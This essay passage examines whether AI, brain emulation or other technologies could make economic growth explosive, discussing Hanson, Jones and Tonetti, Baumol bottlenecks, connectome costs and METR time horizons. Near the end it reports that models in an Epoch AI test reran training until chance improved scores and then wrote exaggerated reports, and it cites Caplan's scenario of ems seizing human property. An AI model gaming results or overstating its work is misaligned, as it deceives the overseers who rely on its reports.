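Jones suggests that automation and AI might produce enough ideas to keep living standards rising with fewer people. In his equation, if β is 3, growth of 1% a year requires total research effort to rise by 3% a year. With the population falling by 1% a year, AI would have to raise the output of each remaining person by about 4% every year. To avoid the ceiling, AI would only have to offset the fall in population, and growth would then slow without ever stopping.

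Hanson evidently accepts that full human-level AI would prevent the decline, but in the same exchange on his blog he dismisses AI "far short of that" as making little difference. By Jones's arithmetic, this is too pessimistic. A tool that doubled every researcher's output once would offset about 70 years of population decline at 1% a year. That would only postpone the problem, but Hanson's argument is about a deadline, so a 70-year delay matters a great deal.

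The reply assumes that AI of this kind arrives while there are still enough people and money to develop it, and that it speeds up research as a whole rather than a few convenient parts. Hanson judged around 2023 that reaching human level in time would be difficult. AI has advanced so far since then that this judgement is now the weakest step in his argument. His more recent posts leave his view unclear. *AI is Acceleration* suggests that competition among AIs or ems could end cultural drift sooner, but gives no date. In 2026, a reader of another post remarked that he seemed to have changed his mind about how soon such AI would come. The response, again evidently his, was "I said nothing about timescales here."

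Assuming that growth continues raises AI's probability more if growth itself depends on new technology. Suppose that growth will end this century unless some new technology sustains it. In the fictitious table, the 24% for growth without a transformation would then move to stagnation, and growth would continue in only 36% of futures. AI accounts for 24 of those 36 points, so its probability given continued growth would rise from 40% to 67%, although its overall probability would still be 24%.

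## What must a technology do to speed up the whole economy?

Hanson settles on brain emulation mainly by ruling out the alternatives. His article for IEEE Spectrum starts from diminishing returns, the idea that a huge improvement in one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only a little. Computers double their power for the price every couple of years, for example, but someone typing a letter hardly notices. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of economic activity, so an advance confined to any one of them cannot multiply the growth of the whole economy.

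That reasoning excludes fusion power, which would at best make energy very cheap. Hanson applies it explicitly to radical nanotechnology, or molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products atom by atom. He argues that it would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he put at less than 10% of American GDP in 2008. He had already debated nanotechnology by email with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised it. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* records his doubt that the transition would be as sudden as Drexler feared.

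That leaves human time and attention. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, and Hanson thinks much of the other third pays for labour indirectly, since company profits largely reward entrepreneurs' earlier efforts. A technology that could replace human labour, or greatly improve it, would affect every sector at once.

### A thousandfold improvement in a tenth of the economy

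Suppose 10 of an economy's 100 workers produce energy, and a new technology makes them 1,000 times more productive. The effect on total output depends on how well energy can replace other things.

Suppose 10 of an economy's 100 workers produce energy, and a new technology makes them a thousand times more productive. If energy cannot replace other goods at all, people want energy and everything else in fixed proportions, like tyres and cars. Producing the old amount of energy now takes a hundredth of a worker, which frees 9.99 workers for other jobs. The economy can make its old basket of goods with 90.01 workers, so all 100 can make 100/90.01 = 1.11 baskets, an 11% rise in output. A millionfold improvement would add almost nothing more, because there were only ten workers to free.

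Economists often assume easier replacement and use a Cobb-Douglas function:

output = E^0.1 × R^0.9

E is energy and R is everything else. People now spend a tenth of their income on energy however cheap it gets, because they keep finding new uses for it. The ten workers stay where they are and produce 1,000 times as much. Total output is multiplied by 1,000^0.1, which is almost exactly 2.

A doubling is a large gain, but on Hanson's figures the industrial economy already doubles every 15 years. The slow end of the forecast in his article is a doubling every month. To achieve that, a sector with a 10% share of the economy would have to double its own productivity about every three days.

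The evidence favours something closer to fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a computer chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Under Cobb-Douglas, that share would have stayed constant. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based partly on a survey of estimates for capital and labour. At that value, even infinite productivity in a tenth of the economy would raise output by about 5% if production elsewhere stayed the same, or 16% if the freed workers could move to the rest of the economy.

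A sector with a small share of the economy can add only a limited amount to total output, but its failure can do far more damage than its share suggests. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small productivity change in one sector affects total output in proportion to the sector's sales as a share of GDP. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that for large changes this rule is exact only in a Cobb-Douglas economy, where those shares stay constant. When goods complement one another, the rule overstates large gains and understates large losses. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, but losing most of the electricity would do far more damage than losing most of Walmart. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output by 0.61%, nearly three times what oil's share alone would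 suggest.

### Workers that the economy can manufacture

Labour's large share of the economy is not enough to make growth explosive. In the example with fixed proportions, a sector with two thirds of the workers could at most triple the economy's output, however productive it became. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where productivity becomes infinite in half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of GDP. Their formula gives a one-time gain in output of about 19%.

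But labour also differs from energy or steel in that the economy cannot manufacture it. Suppose output depends on technology (A), capital (K) and labour (L):

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

People can build more capital out of this year's output, but the workforce grows only as fast as the population. Doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%, and the next 26% requires twice as much new capital, so investment alone cannot sustain growth. In the long run, output grows at the rate of population growth plus one and a half times the rate at which technology improves.

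Now let factories build machines that can do everything a worker does. Investment then increases L as well as K, and doubling both doubles output, so returns to investment no longer fall. With technology fixed, the equation becomes

growth rate = s × B − d

where s is the share of output invested, B is the yearly output from each unit of the combined stock of capital and machine workers, and d is the share of that stock that wears out each year. The birth rate has dropped out. If s is 30%, B is 0.5 and d is 5%, the economy grows by 10% a year indefinitely without any new ideas. An invention that doubled B would raise growth to 25% a year, whereas in an economy with human workers it would raise the level of output once. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach the same conclusion: once machines do every task, steady technical progress makes growth accelerate.

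Hanson built a more cautious version in 1998. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the steady growth rate is

growth rate = (a + ℓn + cp) / (1 − k − c)

Hanson gives human labour a weight of 0.25 in production, ordinary capital 0.5 and computers 0.02. General technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year, and computers get cheaper at a rate of about 35% a year, so their prices halve every two years. With these values, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. When computers can do all human work, labour's weight of 0.25 moves to computers, growth jumps to 45% a year and the doubling time falls to 18 months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months.

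Most of that jump comes from the falling price of computers. If p were zero, moving the 0.25 would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3%. (To be conservative, Hanson chose weights that add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output.) His result therefore depends on machine workers getting cheaper for as long as the fast growth lasts. Even then, the economy takes a year and a half to double, far longer than the weeks or months he extrapolates from past growth modes.

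A manufactured workforce could also do research. By Bloom's estimates, steady growth needs about eight times as many researchers for each doubling of knowledge. A human population growing by 1% a year takes about 210 years to grow eightfold, while a machine workforce that doubled every 18 months would take four and a half years.

This second loop could be very powerful, but nobody knows how strong it is. If technology improves with production experience in Hanson's model, shifting less than 4% of labour's weight to machines cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Shifting slightly more leaves no steady growth rate, so the model is too sensitive to supply a forecast. Aghion and colleagues show that fully automated research could produce infinite income in finite time, but only if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. They note that machines might be better at finding ideas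 without increasing the number there are to find.

### Tasks that stay slow

The main objection is that machines may never do everything. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth expand. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives everyday examples. Televisions and food have become cheap, but they are poor substitutes for health care and education, which have stayed labour-intensive and take up a growing share of income.

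Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Machines keep speeding up the tasks that 90 of them do, while the other 10 do care work that never gets faster. Suppose also that people want the two kinds of work in fixed proportions.

| Productivity in the fast tasks | Total output | Workers in care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 31 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 47 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99 |

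The first doubling of productivity raises output by 82%, and the fourth by only 36%. Total output can never exceed ten times its starting level, because at that point everyone would work in care. A much milder form of this process has already slowed growth. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that it took 20 percentage points off the total rise in American productivity between 1948 and 2014.

Hanson's model understates this problem. He describes jobs as strong complements, but his equations are Cobb-Douglas, which lets abundant machine work make up for scarce human work. Reserving some jobs for people therefore adds only nine months to his doubling time. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, any essential task that always required people would eventually slow growth to the rate at which people get better at that task, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year.

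His best answer is that it matters whether machines take over tasks one by one or many at once. Automation has usually removed one task at a time and made people more valuable at the rest. When factories began mass-producing cars, saddle makers lost income, but machinists and car designers gained because more money depended on their work. But if a machine had roughly human abilities at everything, a small further fall in its price would make it cheaper than people for a vast range of jobs at once. An emulation should have such abilities by design, at least for mental work, whereas other AI could be superhuman at some tasks and useless at others.

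Some bottlenecks would remain even after complete automation. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. If energy or some other physical input is essential and hard to improve, it will limit growth even if digital minds are cheap.

Forecasts differ on how long bottlenecks would delay rapid growth. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation continues at its historical pace, and find incomes in 2060 only 13% above the existing trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), gives a figure of 13% annual growth for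 that faster case but expects at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their different views on bottlenecks.

Historical data cannot settle this question. Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks automated since 1950 by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". They infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across private business. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points. In their slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that will always need people for 3% of tasks.

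### Would the rule have missed the Industrial Revolution?

The technologies most associated with industrialisation began in small sectors. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam together made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) found that steam only caught up with water as a source of power in 1830, when steam engines were still only about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Steam engines burned too much coal to replace water wheels in many uses until engineers learned to build safe high-pressure boilers. In 1870, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

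An economist who applied Hanson's rule in 1780 would have rejected steam, and would have been right in accounting terms. Crafts estimates that steam added very little to growth before 1830 and contributed most between 1850 and 1875, with the help of the railways. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), the published version of his paper, dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Even then, steam added less to annual productivity growth in Britain than information technology did in the United States between 1974 and 1990. But the same economist would also have rejected cotton and iron, and might have concluded that no great change was coming.

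The best reply is that the rule should apply to how much of the economy a technology can eventually reach, rather than to the sector where it starts. In Hanson's own theory of growth modes, each new mode begins as a small, fast-growing sector. Cotton could never have become most of the economy, but steam engines spread from pumping water out of mines to driving mills, trains and ships. Steam was a general-purpose technology, meaning one used across most of the economy. It was also part of a much wider habit of invention, which no single sector's share could measure. Hanson's 1998 condition for explosive growth already allows for this, because it requires a technology to improve "almost all forms of capital and investment".

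With this reply the rule still holds, but it is harder to use, because nobody in 1780 could have listed the eventual uses of engines. The reply also weakens the case against molecular manufacturing. If that technology could make buildings, vehicles and power stations as well as factory goods, it would make nearly all capital cheaper, and capital earns about a third of income. Under Cobb-Douglas, capital that cost a thousandth as much would eventually raise output about 32-fold, nearly as much as the world economy grew in the twentieth century. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were 0.3, even unlimited capital would add only about 19%. In both cases growth would slow again once the capital was in place, because the supply of workers would still depend on births.

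The potential gains from fusion are more limited. If energy's share is 5%, a thousandfold improvement would raise output by about 41% under Cobb-Douglas and 5% with fixed proportions. Fusion would be unlikely to make energy anywhere near a thousand times cheaper, since power stations and transmission lines would still cost money to build.

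## How close is brain emulation, and what would it change?

Brain emulation would meet Hanson's condition by replacing human labour in all mental work. But nobody has yet emulated any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

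### From a brain to a running model

The first step is to scan the brain, which destroys it. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, uses a polymer like the one in nappies to swell the tissue to as much as 20 times its size. Ordinary light microscopes can then show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Researchers can also stain particular proteins that help determine how strongly a synapse acts. Electron microscopes barely show these proteins.

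The second step is to learn the rules by which neurons fire and change, which requires studying living brains. Researchers insert electrodes, or genetically alter neurons so that they glow when active. Ideally they also switch individual neurons on and off to see how the others respond. In the third step, a computer runs the finished model and connects it to a real or virtual body.

A simple and common model of a neuron shows what the first two steps contribute:

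τ × dV/dt = −V + g × Σ A_ij × s_j

V is the voltage of neuron i, measured from its resting level. Signals s_j from other neurons raise or lower it, and it leaks away at a rate set by τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, negative if they inhibit firing, and g converts that number into a strength. The scan provides A but not g, τ or the threshold, all of which vary between neurons in a real brain.

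The worm *C. elegans* shows the problem with having a scan without the rules. Biologists published its connectome in 1986 but still cannot reproduce its full behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment that stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, across more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

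In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), explains that they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons. They also gave each neuron only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model did not reproduce anyone's memories or skills. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours.

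Most existing models also keep A fixed, so they cannot learn. In a living brain, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and over days it adds and removes whole connections, a process called plasticity. A model with fixed connections can react to what it senses, and activity circulating among its neurons can hold information for a short time. Once that activity fades, the model returns to its earlier state and will respond to the same event as it did the first time. An em like this would resemble a person who cannot form lasting memories. Its owner could restart it for short tasks that the original person already knew how to do, but could never train it for a new job. The rules of plasticity are especially hard to discover because scanning destroys the tissue, so nobody can scan the same synapse before and after it changes.

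### Worms, fish and flies

Researchers have mapped about ten worm nervous systems, but their best recordings cover only half the neurons in a worm held still, and less than a third in one free to crawl, because it twists so much that software loses track of its cells. One recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic sensory responses and a realistic zigzag crawl. Schons argues that the lack of a worm emulation is weak evidence against brain emulation in general, because small animals can be harder to record than larger ones. That is reasonable, but the same difficulty means that nobody has tested whether complete data would be enough.

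Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can film most of the brain at work and then scan the same animal. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish this way. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that a preliminary version of a dataset combining activity and wiring is now public, though a fully corrected map of the zebrafish brain is still to come.

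The best brain maps are of fruit flies. In September 2026 an international team published the complete connectome of a male fly's central nervous system. HHMI Janelia had announced a version of it in October 2025. It contains 166,700 neurons and 125 million connections, more neurons than any earlier whole-brain map. It was the first to show a fly's brain and nerve cord connected through an intact neck, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

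Simulated flies attracted far more public attention. Most are based on a 2024 model of the female fly's brain. The model uses the equation above, with the same τ and threshold for every neuron and a single value of g found by trial and error. When its creators activated the neurons that detect sugar, the neurons that control feeding responded much as they do in real flies. This is impressive for such a crude model and suggests that wiring alone determines much of simple behaviour, although most of the virtual brain was silent during the test.

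In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of a fly's brain. Eon's staff set by hand how strongly those neurons affect the body. Separate controllers, which engineers trained to imitate walking flies, produce the leg movements, and the visual system hardly influences behaviour. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

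The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concludes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. When the male fly connectome was released in September, hobbyists posted videos that appeared to show fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined the demonstrations and found that most did not contain a working loop from sensation to movement. One that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

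Lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful emulation. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), neuroscientists at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The result walked very much like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the translating network had evidently learned to produce the walk from whatever signals it received. A better test would be whether a model predicts the activity of neurons it was not fitted to, especially after an experimenter has silenced some of them.

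### The cost of a map

Nobody has a connectome of a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest densely mapped piece is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of its neurons. The American programme BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

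The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are bigger and more branched, so checking the map of each one costs about $1,000 before any other expense. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the total cost will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030. It would have to fall further for a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and would still cost about $86 billion to map at that price.

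| Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

Human checking accounts for most of the expense. At the pace of the male fly project, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour, even if human neurons were as simple as a fly's. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER cuts the checking about 80-fold, which would still leave nearly 300,000 years. Another approach gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, so that software is less likely to confuse it with its neighbours. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and need up to $21 billion for checking alone. In an essay, Schons now says $100 million and five years might be enough, although elsewhere in it he puts the cost of the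 first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions.

Recording neural activity is further behind, and more funding may not solve the problem. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would take 700 times as many measurements, and doing the same for a human brain would take 860,000 times as many. Light cannot reach most of a large living brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning in small animals how a neuron's shape and proteins determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to scans of larger brains, but no one has shown that this works.

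### When could it arrive?

The best-known forecast comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. It supposes that emulation arrives when the slowest of three requirements is ready:

arrival date = max(hardware, scanning, neuroscience)

Sandberg generated 100,000 random scenarios. They differed in how much biological detail an emulation needs, how quickly computers improve, how much a project can spend on computing (from $1 million to $1 billion), and how long the research takes. The median arrival date for brain emulation was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, with only 2.4% before 2040.

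These dates assume that emulation is possible at all. Even then, computers never became powerful enough in 20% of the scenarios. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, that share rose to 51%, although the median date among the scenarios that succeeded moved only to 2059. He says the model largely combines his own guesses. It is mainly useful for showing how those guesses interact, and its median date is little more reliable than they are.

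Schons thinks researchers could emulate a brain of under a million neurons in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. His error bars suggest that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which could push the human date into the 2090s. His budget for the human emulation also looks low, because he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

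Both forecasts leave out AGI. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule dramatically, because much of the work involves slow physical steps with tissue, and a delay in any of them holds up the rest. More money could make a big difference, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Hanson's em economy

Hanson's argument depends on emulation becoming possible before anyone can build an equally capable mind by design, whether or not that happens soon. He made the case in 2008 and expanded it in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). A new computer can run a program written for an old one by imitating the old machine's basic operations, and nobody has to know how the program works. In the same way, engineers who could model each type of brain cell well enough could copy a mind without understanding thought. In an email discussion in *Critical take on The Age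 of Em* (2016), Hanson compared the brain to tangled financial software from decades ago that survives only as machine code. Working out a general design from such code would be very hard, but nobody would need that design to copy the code.

Copying a brain still requires a good understanding of its cells, including the rules of plasticity, and this is where knowledge is weakest. Schons also expects the first emulations to lack any particular person's memories or personality, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Hanson's scenario requires a copy of a specific person, because the economic value lies in skills that person spent decades acquiring. The two ideas are compatible if all human brains follow the same rules and differ mainly in their wiring, because a company could then learn the rules from many brains and apply them to a detailed scan of one. If the rules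 also differ from person to person, the emulation might start with the right memories but become less like the original person as it learned.

If copying works, a company could train one em as an engineer and make a million copies. Hanson expects competition among copies to push wages down to roughly the cost of running the computer. Most ems would descend from fewer than a thousand people, chosen for their productivity, and a typical one would think about a thousand times faster than a human. The economy would double every month or so. The era might last only one or two calendar years, but the 12 to 24 doublings in that time would multiply output by between 4,000 and 17 million.

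Hanson's formal model of machine labour has the economy doubling every 18 months, so monthly doubling needs further support. His extrapolation from past growth modes provides some, but it rests on very few cases. He also argues, in a passage Bryan Caplan quotes in *Hanson's Predictions*, that fiercer competition would replace inefficient products and arrangements more quickly. This could raise growth, but the argument doesn't show that the economy would double every month.

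### What an em would cost to run

On present hardware, ems would be far too expensive to use as workers. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with very simple neurons needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing, holds 80 gigabytes, so the model would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them. If each rents for $2 an hour, an em would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even this assumes that the em runs at human speed. The Fudan simulation was far slower, mainly because its chips spent so much time waiting for data from one another.

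A skilled person who costs $100 an hour is 200 to 800 times cheaper than an emulation at today's computer prices. But Hanson describes an economy with cheap computers. If prices halve every two years, as he assumed in 1998, the gap closes in 15 to 19 years, before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Sandberg's model also suggests that emulations could be cheap enough to compete with people when they arrive, depending on which requirement is met last. If it is hardware, the first emulations cost between $1 million and $1 billion each, and he thinks they start to compete with people at about $1 million. If it is scanning or neuroscience, computers have had time to get cheaper, and a project could often run many emulations at once. This second outcome is more likely than it looked in 2014, because the shortage today is of biological data rather than computing power.

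Monthly doubling sets a much stricter condition. An em working around the clock for $100 an hour would earn $72,000 in a 30-day month. For the economy to double in that time, those earnings would have to pay for another em's computer, plus a share of the power stations and factories that support it. Even at $20,000 each, 20,000 chips cost $400 million, over 5,000 times what the em would earn. Closing that gap would take about 25 years if prices halved every two years. Faster ems would not help, because they need proportionally more computing power, as Sandberg notes.

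On these sums, emulation within a decade would probably be a scientific instrument rather than a source of labour, but by the 2060s ems could plausibly be cheap. That depends on computing prices continuing to fall, particularly for memory, which has tended to improve more slowly than processors.

How much detail an emulation needs matters just as much. If a few numbers per synapse are enough, the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips is about right, and clever programming might reduce that number. If an emulation has to track the proteins inside each neuron, Sandberg's model suggests it may never be feasible.

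Hanson also assumes that ems would have no cheaper rivals. The chips that run one em could run many copies of an AI system instead. An AI doing the same work would not have to imitate the parts of the brain that control breathing or balance, and its designers could keep improving it. Falling computer prices would help both, so cheaper hardware alone would not make ems competitive with AI.

### Caplan's criticism

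Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, has criticised the book at length. On Econlib he objected, fairly, that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacks extraordinary evidence.

Caplan's other main complaint is about which people would become ems. He thinks owners would copy the most docile and hard-working people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90% of the book's details wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replies that docility makes little difference to most of what he wrote. Caplan's point affects Hanson's picture of how ems would live, and it matters morally if ems can suffer. But it hardly weakens the forecast of rapid growth, since owners could copy obedient workers just as quickly.

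The two also disagree about how safe ordinary humans would be. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property. Ems live so fast that about a hundred generations would pass in a calendar year, so the yearly risk would be around 40%. The 0.5% is only an assumption, but the calculation is correct, and it implies that humans would get little protection from the em era lasting only a few calendar years. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" rather than a guarantee.

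## How strong is the case for artificial intelligence?

Artificial intelligence could do what Hanson expects of ems without copying anyone's brain, and it already does a good deal of paid work. Whether it is on course to replace human labour across the economy depends on what AI systems can do and how much they add to economic output. By the end of 2026 their abilities had grown very fast, but their effect on national output was still small enough to be disputed.

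### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to AI models and to skilled people. It times the people, then fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours would succeed at 80% of 10-hour tasks.

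| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | late 2026 | about a working week |

The first five figures come from *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. Even specialists have underestimated the pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

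The individual figures are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but hardly affect the doubling time. The difficulty of a tenfold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so the tenfold rise between GPT-4 and o1 was a smaller achievement than the tenfold rise that followed.

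A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's tasks have mostly had answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. For their November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also tested work that requires judgement (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The best models had nevertheless improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

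Records from inside AI companies show a much larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolation for September was 26.7 hours, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Employees may give AI unusually awkward tasks, and some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone, but it is hard to see how this could explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. In a smaller test, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

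AI's results in mathematics go beyond artificial tests and show that it can produce new knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. But a mathematician or a computer can check a proof line by line, which is impossible for a business strategy or a new research programme. None of this evidence concerns nursing, cooking or building, where a machine would also need a capable body.

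### Can AI do AI research?

AI research employs few people, but AI that improved AI could speed up progress on every other kind of task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI, which gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and asked each to invent a better way to train AI. Epoch AI then compared the results with a method humans had recently developed for teaching an AI from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

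GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that exaggerated their success. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still could not match it, so knowing the method was not enough. These results come from one task. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse on it.

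Other tests are consistent with this. Prime Intellect, which develops open AI models, had several models spend days trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. The best did much better than the rest, but none found a fundamentally new method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected the results.

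METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concludes that help from AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

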